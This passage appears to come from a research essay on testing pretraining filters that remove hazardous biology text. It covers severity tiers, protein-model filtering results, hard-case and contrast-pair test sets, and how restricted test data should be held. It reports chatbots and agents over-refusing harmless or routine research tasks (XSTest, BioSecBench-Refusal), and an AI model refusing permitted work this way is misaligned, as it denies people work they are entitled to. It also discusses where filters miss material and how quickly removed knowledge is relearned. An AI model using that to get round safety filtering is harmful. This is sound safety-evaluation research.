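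These ratings were of whole plans. Documents may be easier to rate, because a rater can check whether a text includes quantities and instructions for when a step fails without predicting whether an attack would succeed. Raters could apply the accuracy and completeness scales to documents with little change. Even raters who disagree about the exact probability of success may agree that a protocol is more useful than a news story, which is enough to sort documents into tiers.

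But even a low error rate can distort measured recall in the top tier, because so few documents belong there. In the two-filter example, suppose raters mistook 1 per cent of the 9,000 general documents for protocols. That would add 90 documents to the 100 real protocols, and filter A would catch about 89 of the 90. Its measured recall would be (60 + 89) / 190, or 78 per cent, instead of the true 60 per cent. Filter B's would rise only from 90 to 92 per cent, so the gap between the filters would shrink from 30 points to 14.

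The opposite error does less damage. If raters missed 10 of the 100 protocols at random, the top tier would be smaller, but the filter's recall on it would stay about the same. A developer with a limited budget for experts should therefore have a second expert read everything in the top tier, which in this example is 190 of the 10,000 documents. The second reading would not help if the missed protocols were those that look most like ordinary laboratory work, since a filter might miss them too.

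### Useful to whom?

Experts may also disagree because they have different readers in mind. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education, who could not turn instructions into action, and people with substantial training, who could already do much of the work without a model. For the biological plans, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, and anyone with a life sciences degree was ineligible.

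The same reasoning applies to a document. Suppose would-be attackers fall into several groups, and group *k* makes up a share *π*ₖ of them. If *s*ₖ is the group's chance of success without the document and *s*ₖ′ is its chance with it, then the document's severity is

*π*₁(*s*₁′ − *s*₁) + *π*₂(*s*₂′ − *s*₂) + *π*₃(*s*₃′ − *s*₃)

The yeast example shows how this can reverse the order of two documents. The following chances of growing a dangerous strain are invented:

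| Reader | Without either text | With the protocol | With the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training in biology | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| One or two courses | 10% | 50% | 13% |
| Specialist | 90% | 91% | 95% |

The protocol raises the student's chance by 40 percentage points and the specialist's by one. The review, which compares strains, raises the student's by three points and the specialist's by five. The protocol would therefore be about 13 times as severe as the review if all the attackers were students, but the review would be five times as severe as the protocol if they were all specialists. In a mixed group, the protocol is more severe as long as students make up more than about 10 per cent.

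The published scales suit different readers. The top biosecurity levels contain measurements that would help someone design a more dangerous virus, a task for specialists with suitable software. Novices produced the plans that Gupta and colleagues tested. Marshall and colleagues label each BioTIER prompt with the presumed skill of the person asking, as low, medium or high, so a developer could separate the prompts by skill level. A developer could likewise give each document one tier for novices and another for specialists, and report recall for both.

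Ratings for a filter also have to account for the model through which the text reaches the attacker. A student who could not follow a specialist review alone might understand it with a model's explanation. Raters should therefore ask what the student could do with the help of a model that had learned the text. This is harder to judge than what the student could do with the text alone, and raters could easily overestimate it. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' overall performance on virology-related laboratory work, although there were signs that it helped with individual steps.

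### Removing a narrow tier

Even if raters can order documents by severity, the most severe documents may not provide most of the uplift. In the two-filter example, the general documents have almost as much total weight as the protocols because there are 90 times as many. Uplift is concentrated in the top tier only if severity rises much faster from tier to tier than the number of documents falls.

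A developer could test this by removing different tiers from the training data and comparing what the models lose. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did this with protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as a text model learns to predict words.

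Maiwald and colleagues defined six tiers of viral proteins, each contained in the one before. Tier 0 holds all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The next tiers narrow this to all viruses (tier 1), viruses that infect eukaryotes (tier 2), viruses that infect humans (tier 3), pathogens on official control lists (tier 4) and influenza A (tier 5). They trained some models with tier 0, 1, 2 or 3 removed and others on all 49.5 million sequences. They never removed tier 4 or 5 alone, and used them only to test the models.

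The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on viral and non-viral proteins in three ways: predicting hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 650 million parameters, the largest size for which they removed tier 3, the first and last tests gave these results on viral proteins:

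| Removed from training | Sequences removed | Share of collection | Increase in error on hidden amino acids | Change in accuracy on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-infecting viruses (tier 3) | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 | −0.41 points |
| All viruses (tier 1) | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 | −1.70 points |
| All viruses and close relatives (tier 0) | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | 0.161 | −3.60 points |

The error is cross-entropy, measured in nats, and higher is worse. On the first test, the narrow filter achieved 63 per cent of the broad filter's effect while removing about 1/42 as many sequences. On the contact test, it achieved only 11 per cent. Predictions for non-viral proteins barely changed in either case.

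The first result is probably due in part to the choice of test sequences. Human-infecting viruses supplied 43 per cent of the viral sequences in that test but only 13 per cent of those in the training collection, so a filter aimed at them was bound to look effective. The contact test used viral proteins with known structures and did not sample them by tier. The contact result may also reflect the task, because general folding principles apply to many proteins and a model can therefore learn about contacts in one virus from proteins in another.

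The effect was also concentrated in an unexpected place. When the researchers removed all viruses, the error on hidden amino acids rose as follows for each group of test sequences:

| Group | Increase in error | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other human-infecting viruses | 0.361 | 81.6% |
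| Pathogens on control lists | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Most of the increase came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted better than any other. At 3 billion parameters, this family accounted for about 78 per cent of the total increase among families with at least 20 test sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering worsened predictions of mutation effects. The two groups at the top of the scale contributed less than 6 per cent of the increase.

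The models lost the most skill on the viruses they had learned most about, and the danger ranking did not predict which viruses those would be. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use severity ratings instead of measuring what a model learns. The ratings could still be right, because a small loss of skill on a very dangerous virus may matter more than a large loss on another. Maiwald and colleagues stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

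Two further results suggest that a small amount of the right data can have a large effect. At 650 million parameters, removing some virus families had little effect on predictions for the families that remained, so the models' performance on a family depended mainly on that family's own sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model further on the removed viral sequences, it matched the unfiltered one on the group of other human-infecting viruses by the first check, after about 131 million tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the original training. But those tokens came together at the end of training, whereas the documents a filter misses are scattered through the corpus.

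### From sequences to text

The protein experiment is a cleaner test than anyone could run on web pages, which limits how far its results apply to them. Public databases record which virus a sequence comes from and what that virus infects, so the researchers could assign sequences to tiers by looking them up instead of asking raters to grade them. Their filters also removed essentially all of each tier. The experiment therefore shows what a model loses when a tier is gone, but a developer whose filter catches 60 per cent of protocols needs to know what the model learns from the other 40 per cent.

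The tiers also differ more in subject than in usefulness. On the scale Bloomfield and colleagues propose, plain viral sequences are BDL-1 at most, so the experiment took place within the bottom two levels. A comparable text filter would remove everything written about one group of yeasts, then everything about yeast. Removing the protocols and leaving the news stories would be more like removing laboratory measurements and leaving the sequences.

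Text is probably also more repetitive than the protein collection Maiwald and colleagues used, which keeps one representative from each cluster of similar proteins. On the web, a procedure may appear in a paper, a student's notes and an online discussion. A filter that removed only documents laid out as protocols could leave much of the same information behind, so a narrow filter might achieve less on text than it did on proteins. However, if text on a specialised subject is removed, a model may have few other places to learn it from, as with the viral sequences.

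### Many mild documents

Some people doubt that the most severe documents matter so much. They think a model's ability to help with a dangerous task comes from thousands of individually harmless texts on laboratory technique, cell biology and why experiments fail. A capable model can combine these and work out much of what a protocol says. If so, removing the few worst documents would achieve little, and removing enough to matter would take out a large part of the biology in the corpus. Developers who weighted recall by severity would then focus on the wrong documents.

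The contact results support this view, since almost nine tenths of the effect came from sequences outside the narrow tier. The error on human-infecting viruses supports it too. At 650 million parameters, when a filter had already removed all of those viruses, also removing the other viruses and the close relatives raised the error on the largest human-infecting group by another 0.098. That increase must come from losing the milder data, which had evidently taught the model something about the more dangerous viruses.

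Maiwald and colleagues also gave the 3-billion-parameter models further training on laboratory measurements of mutations. When they used only non-viral proteins, the filtered model's average rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. The harmless data improved both models at the task but did not replace most of what the filter had removed. On 16 other viral assays with no close relatives in the training data, the further training closed 33 per cent of the filtered model's original gap.

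Bloomfield and colleagues rank measurements of what viruses do above plain sequences, but several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They concede that their levels will need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

There is less evidence from text. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, removing articles on neighbouring subjects as well as biology made little further difference, which counts against the idea that knowledge of a subject is spread widely over neighbouring fields. But the experiment measured how well the model predicted biology articles, which is a different skill from working out a procedure from background knowledge.

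Both sides could be partly right, because a protocol may be useful only to a model that also has the background to interpret it. As a crude illustration, suppose that uplift is proportional to the share of background documents a filter misses multiplied by the share of protocols it misses. If reviews supply the background, filters A and B both miss 5 per cent of it. A then leaves 2 per cent of the unfiltered uplift (0.05 × 0.40) and B leaves 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10). If general documents supply the background, A misses only 1 per cent of it and leaves 0.4 per cent of the uplift (0.01 × 0.40), slightly less than B, which still leaves 0.5 per cent. No set of fixed weights can represent this, because the value of catching a protocol depends on how much of the background the filter has also caught.

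An experiment on a harmless subject could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train one model without the protocols, another without an equal number of randomly chosen reviews and news stories, and a third without any documents on the subject, then ask each for written answers about procedures. If removing the protocols alone eliminated most of the model's skill, developers should judge filters mainly by recall on protocols. If it reduced skill no more than removing the same number of other documents, ordinary recall would be good enough.

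## Building test sets from hard cases

Researchers would have to train several models to find out whether protocols provide most of the uplift. Testing whether a filter misses protocols takes far fewer resources, but it requires a labelled test set that includes documents that are mainly procedure. The test set O'Brien and colleagues built has no such documents.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants to filter out any text that would teach a model to practise medicine. The filter has high recall on an ordinary test set, but the developer doesn't know whether it recognises medical instructions or only the names of diseases.

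### Tiers, forms and languages

The developer first defines the severity tiers, with a written rule and a few examples for each. The lowest tier might contain general accounts of illness, the middle one review articles, and the top one instructions that a reader could follow at the bedside. The developer has to set the tiers before anyone runs the filter, because a developer who has seen which documents the filter missed will be tempted to rate them as less severe.

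The next step is to cross the three tiers with six forms a document might take: a full paper, a methods section on its own, a thesis, a forum answer, a table, and scanned text. A filter could catch a procedure in a paper, where the introduction explains what it is for, and miss the same procedure in a table. Testing each combination in three languages makes 54 cells, and each cell needs its own documents.

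Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a grid of this kind for testing language software, in *Beyond Accuracy*. Its rows are abilities, such as understanding negation, and its columns are types of test. They tried it on three commercial systems that judge whether a comment is positive or negative. All three failed on at least 90 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a trial, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

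*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026), a study of software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, offers a guide to how many documents each cell needs. If a developer uses *n* hazardous examples to set the threshold, the lowest average miss rate that Hasan's method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 documents, and 1 per cent requires 99. The guarantee assumes that later documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Hasan tested the screen on unfamiliar families of toxins, allowing for the difference raised the guaranteed ceiling on the miss rate from 5 per cent to between 24 and 49 per cent. A developer who can't find enough documents for all 54 cells should begin with the 18 in the top tier.

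### Finding and labelling the documents

To fill the top-tier cells of a hazard filter's test set, the developer needs proxy documents that are procedural, close in subject to the hazardous material and safe to handle. If none exist, the developer can use the same method to build a second filter for a harmless subject, such as medicine, and test that instead. This would show whether the method tends to miss procedures, but not whether the real blocklist contains the right terms.

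The documents in a cell should also be independent of one another. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build software that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated them all from nine sentences by varying the greetings, times and closing remarks. Bayizere's quality check counts distinct sentences, so it withheld results for 38 cells. A developer likewise learns little more from ten rewrites of one protocol than from the original, because a filter will tend to catch or miss them together.

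Translation is a poor way to fill the cells for other languages. Someone who didn't speak Kinyarwanda prepared the phrases in Bayizere's first collection from English concepts and machine translation. A Kinyarwanda speaker found them grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. Some cells may also have no sensible content in a given language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a test of hate speech detectors in ten languages, omits two kinds of case from the English original because most of the other languages have no direct equivalent.

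At least two experts should then assign each document to a tier without seeing the filter's score, which might influence their judgement. The developer should also choose the documents without using the filter, because a set of documents it missed would be as misleading as a set it flagged.

Test builders usually discard cases on which experts disagree. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had five people label each of 3,901 short messages. On 22 of them, fewer than four people agreed with the intended label, so the researchers removed those messages and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total. Discarding disputed cases suits a test meant to have clear answers. But if a developer dropped every document of disputed severity, the rest would probably be easier for the filter than the real corpus. It would be better to keep the disputed documents and report recall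 on them separately.

The hazardous and harmless documents should also look alike in every respect unrelated to hazard. If all the procedures come from scanned manuals and all the harmless texts from news sites, a classifier can separate them by layout. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a classifier that distinguished two sets of captions with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers gave both sets the same presentation, the AUC fell to 0.730.

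### Holding out whole sources

Developers usually create a test set by setting aside random documents from the collection they use for training, so the same text can appear in both the training and test sets. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured this overlap in two collections of purchasing records. Under a random split, the text of about 61 per cent of test rows also appeared in the training data. Keeping identical items in the same set reduced this to zero.

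Removing copies is not enough, because documents from one source share authors, layout and favourite terms. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier to tell reliable news articles from unreliable ones. Its accuracy was 97 per cent under a random split but averaged only 80 per cent when the test articles came from websites absent from the training set. A hazard filter would probably lose less accuracy. In the news dataset, every article from a given website had the same label, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the website.

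Holding out whole groups can also expose a weakness that does not show in overall scores. *SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) sorted toxic and harmless proteins into groups by similarity and tested classifiers on groups left out of training. The best classifier's AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, but at a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false positives, the share of toxins it detected fell from 27 to 12 per cent. Each test set had fewer than 180 proteins, so the size of that drop is very uncertain.

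The most extreme result comes from Hasan, who tested a screen that resembles a blocklist. It compares each protein with known toxins, and Hasan left out one family of toxins at a time. To keep misses within the 5 per cent limit, the threshold had to be so low that the screen flagged every harmless protein in every test. Hasan also rebuilt the list of known toxins for each test, so that members of the missing family could not help to identify one another. A developer testing a blocklist needs the same precaution, which means using test sources that supplied neither training documents nor terms for the list.

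The developer can then report recall for each cell, along with the number of documents, the number of separate sources and a confidence interval. With 18 or more cells, one or two will probably look weak by chance, so the developer should retest any weak cells with new documents before changing the filter.

### Matched pairs

High recall in a top-tier cell doesn't show why the filter caught the documents. It might have responded to the procedure, or only to the disease names around it. To find out, the developer needs test documents that contain only one of the two.

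A hard positive lacks the surface signs that a filter relies on. For the medical filter, an example is a page from a nursing manual on measuring blood pressure. It explains how to seat the patient, where to place the cuff and how long to wait between readings, but names no disease. A hard negative has the surface signs without the content. An example is a newspaper report on a charity run in aid of research into diabetes, asthma, leukaemia and several other diseases, which says who won and how much money they raised. (If the report also explained the symptoms, it would belong in the lowest severity tier.)

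Each of these is more informative alongside a partner that looks similar but requires the opposite decision:

| Pair | Document | Correct decision | Filter that relies on disease names | Filter that relies on the form of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to measure blood pressure (hard positive) | Remove | Keeps | Removes |
| 1 | How to check the pressure of a car tyre | Keep | Keeps | Removes |
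| 2 | How to monitor a patient with diabetes | Remove | Removes | Removes |
| 2 | Report on the charity run (hard negative) | Keep | Removes | Keeps |

The filter that relies on disease names fails both pairs because it can't distinguish the two documents in either pair. Neither document in the first pair names a disease, and both documents in the second do. The filter that relies on the form of instructions passes the second pair but fails the first. A filter has to recognise medical procedure to pass both.

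An ordinary test set might contain many documents like the diabetes instructions and few like the blood pressure page. The filter that relies on disease names would then have excellent recall.

A pair counts as correct only if the filter gets both documents right, so a developer can't improve the score just by removing more text. A filter that deletes everything passes no pairs, and a filter that gives both documents in a pair the same score fails that pair at any threshold. Bayizere's project had no such check. Its only acceptance test was recall on critical cases, and a model passed while labelling almost every urgent case as critical.

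Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed this way of scoring in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked experts to make small edits to examples from ten existing test sets so that the correct answer changed. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the edited examples than on the originals. For many of the test sets, producing roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. The researchers did not use models to make the edits, so that the examples would not reflect a particular model's quirks.

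HateCheck applied the idea to content moderation, with 18 kinds of hateful message and 11 kinds of harmless message that resemble them. Two commercial services failed in opposite ways, which a test of only hateful or only harmless messages would not have shown. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw, caught 99 per cent of messages that openly expressed hatred of a group but also flagged 96 per cent of messages that negated a hateful statement, for example by saying that nobody in the group deserved to die. SiftNinja classified 96 per cent of the negated messages correctly but caught only 8 per cent of the openly hateful ones.

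*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach to test whether chatbots refuse harmless questions. It contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as one about how to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the safe questions outright when run with its original system prompt.

Researchers have since written hard cases for more dangerous subjects. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks, such as questions about famous breaches. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14 per cent of these, compared with 0.3 per cent of ordinary harmless requests.

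The closest work in biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI agents refuse dangerous research tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research, many of which use alarming vocabulary, and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard that only careful analysis reveals. Nearly all of the 16 systems tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The two refusal rates were closely correlated across systems (*r* = 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to a shared reliance on surface wording. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, since a stricter system would refuse more of both kinds even if it understood them perfectly. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is much harder to explain any other way. The study tested safeguards on users' requests, so it doesn't show that pretraining filters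 fail in the same way, but it does show that experts can write a test that would detect the failure.

### What happens when a model writes the test

Experts are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to write test documents. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, provides some of the best evidence on the risks of doing this. He audited a commercial service that checks messages for harms such as fraud, romance scams and bullying. His 2,332 test cases were in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Two language models wrote nearly all of them, and he added a small control set from a third:

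| Model that wrote the cases | Cases | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,191 | 93.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,087 | 89.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (control) | 54 | 67.9% | 7.7% |

Only 28 of the control cases were harmful, and the service caught 19 of them, so the confidence interval for recall is 49 to 82 per cent. The control set was also entirely in English, where the service had slightly lower recall than in the other languages. Across all languages, it caught about 92 per cent of the harmful cases written by the other two models, 24 points more than in the control set. The published totals imply that it caught about 89.5 per cent of their harmful English cases, which narrows the gap to about 22 points, still too large to attribute to chance. A stricter threshold can't explain the gap either, because the service also raised more false alarms on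 the control set.

Tuzhykov suggests that the service may be more familiar with the style of the first two models, or that the third may write cases that are harder to classify. Either way, a developer who had used only Claude would have reported a recall of 94 per cent without any sign that the figure depended on which model wrote the cases.

A developer who uses synthetic positives should therefore report recall separately for each language model that wrote them and hold at least one model's documents out of training. A single model wrote all the rewrites in the Deep Ignorance data, so the recall figures can't show how the filter would perform on another model's prose. The developer also needs some documents written by people. Tuzhykov planned a set of these but ran out of time, so nobody knows whether human writing would resemble that of the first two models or the third.

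Models can also fail to write the contrasting cases they are asked for. Tuzhykov asked for harmless versions of harmful messages, with only the harmful elements removed. A fourth model labelled every case without seeing the intended answer. It judged that 38 of Gemini's first 71 attempts were still harmful, compared with 4 of Claude's 90. Tuzhykov rewrote the instructions, regenerated the faulty cases and reviewed every remaining disagreement himself.

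On the final set, the service got both messages right in 139 of 149 matched pairs, a counterexample to the idea that commercial classifiers respond only to vocabulary. Its main weakness was with third-party reports of harm in progress, which made up 9 per cent of the harmful cases. It caught only 64 per cent of these, compared with 95 per cent of messages from perpetrators, though Tuzhykov sent the reports without the optional settings that the service provides for them. The overall recall of 91 per cent does not show this gap, which he found because he had labelled each case by speaker.

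### What the scores mean

Critics could object that hard cases are unrepresentative. A developer who searches for medical procedures that name no disease will find some, but they might be so rare on the web that missing them all would hardly matter. Recall on a set of hard cases is not an estimate of recall on the corpus unless the developer reweights the cases by how common each kind is.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that failure reveals a weakness but success doesn't prove there is none. If the medical filter caught 95 per cent of procedures that name diseases and 40 per cent of those that don't, the developer would know to look for procedures that don't name diseases in a sample of the documents the filter kept. If it caught 95 per cent of both, there would be much less reason to suspect that it relies on disease names. The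 cases have to be realistic, which is more likely if they come from real manuals and forums than if they are invented. Tuzhykov discarded 43 synthetic cases because they were unrealistic.

Developers can also tune a filter to a test, which is sometimes useful. After an early version of XSTest and other criticism, Llama 2's developers removed the model's system prompt, and outright refusals of the safe questions fell from 38 to 14 per cent. But a developer who added every term from the hard positives to a blocklist would raise the filter's score without making it better on other documents.

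The remedy is to keep two sets of hard cases from different sources, one for improving the filter and one for the final measurement. Kramár and colleagues drew their validation and test data from different distributions so that they would not choose thresholds on the kind of data used for the final test. The final set also has to stay out of the training data. Each SITO file contains a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that can reveal whether the file ended up in a model's training data.

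### Who should hold the documents?

The most serious objection is that the test set would itself be dangerous. WMDP-Bio uses proxies for this reason. Sorting hazardous procedures by severity would save a malicious reader even more work, and a list of those a filter missed would be worse still. The closer the proxy documents are to the real material, the more carefully the developer has to handle them.

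Researchers in related fields withhold different parts of their work. Khan publishes database references, labels and group numbers for the proteins but not their sequences. Withholding only the text would not be enough for web documents, because a list of addresses with severity ratings would lead readers to the worst of them. Maiwald and colleagues published their method but withheld the filtered data, the model weights and the code for further training. Wintermute and colleagues released two example tasks and restrict access to the full set of 107. This approach seems best for a hazard filter's top tier, while the harmless medical version could be public so that anyone could check the method.

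A third party, such as a government institute, could hold the restricted set and run the test. CheckList treats the system as a black box, so a tester needs only its decisions, not its training data or internal workings. The developer could give the institute a copy of the filter, and the institute could return the recall for each cell without releasing any documents. This would also make it harder to tune the filter to the test, particularly if the institute limited the number of attempts and replaced some of the documents each year.

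The developer would then be unable to read the missed documents, even though reading them is the easiest way to learn how to fix the misses. The institute could help by describing them in general terms, for example as short documents in a particular language, or by supplying harmless documents that the filter misses for the same reason. It could also let a few of the developer's cleared employees examine the misses on its premises. Results for individual cells might have to stay confidential too, with only the recall for each tier made public.

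The tester also needs to be independent. The vendor of the service had engaged the firm that commissioned and funded the SITO audit to carry out that role. Tuzhykov states that the vendor had no editorial control over the manuscript and could correct only factual errors, and the published weaknesses make that credible. Outsiders will have less chance to check a hazard filter test, because they can't see the test documents. The institute should therefore choose the documents and set the tiers itself, and the developer should agree before the test that the institute may publish the result.

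## What the evidence shows about specialised documents

A test set sorted by severity would show whether a filter catches general discussion of a dangerous subject but misses the specialised documents. Neither of the two main published experiments on removing hazardous text from pretraining data used one. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on machine-written answers to exam questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used papers, rewrites and web pages with yes-or-no labels. The direct evidence is therefore what their filters removed and what their models learned. Researchers have tested other kinds of screening on unfamiliar or severe cases, but they used proteins and chat messages, so the results may not apply to documents.

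### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of scoring a document:

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges whether the text is harmful |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the text against written rules about weapons content |
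| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how well two models predict the text, one of which has had extra training on harmful documents |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but one model has harmful documents in its prompt instead |
| FastText | Uses words and word pairs that it has learned to associate with harm |
| Named entities | Measures how densely the text mentions names on a list of hazardous items |

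On the synthetic test set, the prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one had 0.94. The researchers did not score the named-entity method, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so they scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tested whether either of two additions improved it.

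The named-entity list ran alongside the classifier, and either could flag a document. Adding the list did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing knowledge of weapons and keeping knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the text that contained the listed names. This mildly supports the view that technical documents are easy to catch, since a document with many such names is probably technical, but a protocol that mentions few of them could still get through.

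The other addition was the prompted classifier, used as a second filtering step. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than a model trained with no filtering, even though the classifier should have helped, given its F1 score.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones enough to change which classifier performs best. Harm may also be too subtle to define in a prompt, but a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

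F1 may have been the wrong score for choosing between the classifiers. Depending on precision, an F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92 to 100 per cent, and an F1 of 0.94 with any recall from 89 to 100 per cent. The prompted classifier could therefore have missed more of the harmful documents than the fine-tuned one and still had the higher F1.

The way the filter combined its two steps may also matter. If it removed a document only when both classifiers flagged it, the second step could lower recall at a given threshold but not raise it. That would explain a weaker filter, but not a score above the unfiltered model's. Chance could account for a small rise, because the accuracies that Chen and colleagues publish for their final filter each have a margin of 0.4 points. A difference between two models is therefore uncertain by about 0.6 points, or 7 per cent of the unfiltered model's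 lead over guessing. They also topped up the filtered data from a larger pool to keep the number of documents the same, and some of the replacements may have raised the score by adding relevant material.

The result would also fit the worry about severity, since the prompted classifier might have confirmed openly alarming articles and cleared technical papers. The filter would then have removed mostly text of little use. But Chen and colleagues publish no breakdown of the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed, so this explanation has no more support than the others. The experiment still gives developers good reason to distrust high scores on synthetic documents, because the classifier with the best score made the real filter worse.

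The researchers settled on the fine-tuned classifier alone. At their chosen threshold, it lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

Filtering therefore removed a third of the lead, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities.

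The remaining two thirds may not reflect missed documents, because a model can answer many questions of this kind without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues give separate scores for the 405 biology questions that other models answered correctly from the options alone. The model they trained with the blocklist got 49 per cent of these right and 35 per cent of the rest. These 405 questions make up a third of the test but account for about half of that model's remaining lead over random guessing.

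Chen and colleagues also read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision. They do not describe reading any of the documents the filter kept, which would include any protocols it missed.

### Twelve removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues published 12 documents that their two-stage filter had removed from the annealing data, two chosen at random from each of six sources:

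| Source | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | Review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease | Study of RNA in patients with hepatitis B |
| Web pages | Commentary on transplant rejection in mice | Report on oil prices during the pandemic |
| Wikipedia | Basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19 | Combination antibiotics |
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | Question about reading RNA from single cells | Advice on protecting software from reverse engineering |
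| FLAN, a collection of instruction exercises | Translations into French, one of them about drought | Popular article on the deadliest viruses |
| Camel, a collection of science questions and answers | How to compare protein levels in prostate cancer patients | How to modify an antibiotic to overcome resistance |

Four of the 12 have nothing to do with biology, and one discusses viruses in general terms. The other seven concern biological or medical research, though none looks dangerous. The filter evidently removes a lot of general text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that its false-positive rate is probably high, and say it often flags non-technical articles about the pandemic by mistake.

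Removed documents can't show what the filter missed, so the oil report doesn't establish that the filter is aimed at the wrong documents. The seven research documents are, if anything, slight evidence against the idea that the filter responds only to news coverage, and two of them (on single cells and prostate cancer) concern practical method.

StackExchange would be a good place to look for misses, because people go there for help when something doesn't work. O'Brien and colleagues found that the blocklist and the classifier disagreed far more about StackExchange documents than about scientific papers, and that the classifier cleared many documents the blocklist had flagged. They suggest that most of the flagged documents were false alarms, which is plausible because so much of the site is about programming. But a forum answer about a failed experiment would also be among those documents,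 and it would look less like a research paper than almost anything else the classifier had learned to remove.

Finding misses among all the documents the filter kept would take much more reading. If one in 100,000 kept documents were hazardous, a developer would have to read about 300,000 kept documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hazardous one. Documents with exactly one blocklist match are a more promising group to search, because one more match would have sent them to the classifier.

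### Specialised passages in general documents

A filter can also miss specialised material inside a document about something else. Rathi and Radford give this as a reason to hide single tokens instead of removing documents. When a long, unrelated article contains a short medical passage, a document filter must either discard the whole article or let the model learn from the passage.

The experiment testing this argument used models with 521 million parameters, trained on data filtered at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology. This is direct evidence that document filters either miss some of the target material or remove a lot of harmless text along with it. But the target material was medical text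 of every kind, from passing mentions of an illness to clinical detail, so the experiment does not show that the most useful passages were the most likely to get through the filters.

*DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as a harmless stand-in, compares filtering with a training method that suppresses knowledge of a subject. It found that very little text can undo the effect of filtering. The largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only about 100,000 tokens from PubMed, or 20 papers at 5,000 tokens each, to predict the text as well as the unfiltered model.

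This seems to conflict with the slow relearning that O'Brien and colleagues observed over 305 million tokens. The results probably differ partly because they tested models on exam questions, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary. The 100,000 tokens also came all at once after pretraining, like the viral sequences in the protein experiment. *DETER* did not vary which branches of medicine the classifier missed, and it lists missed subdomains as an open question.

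### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous sequences. The method resembles a blocklist, and researchers have tested it on hazards missing from the lists.

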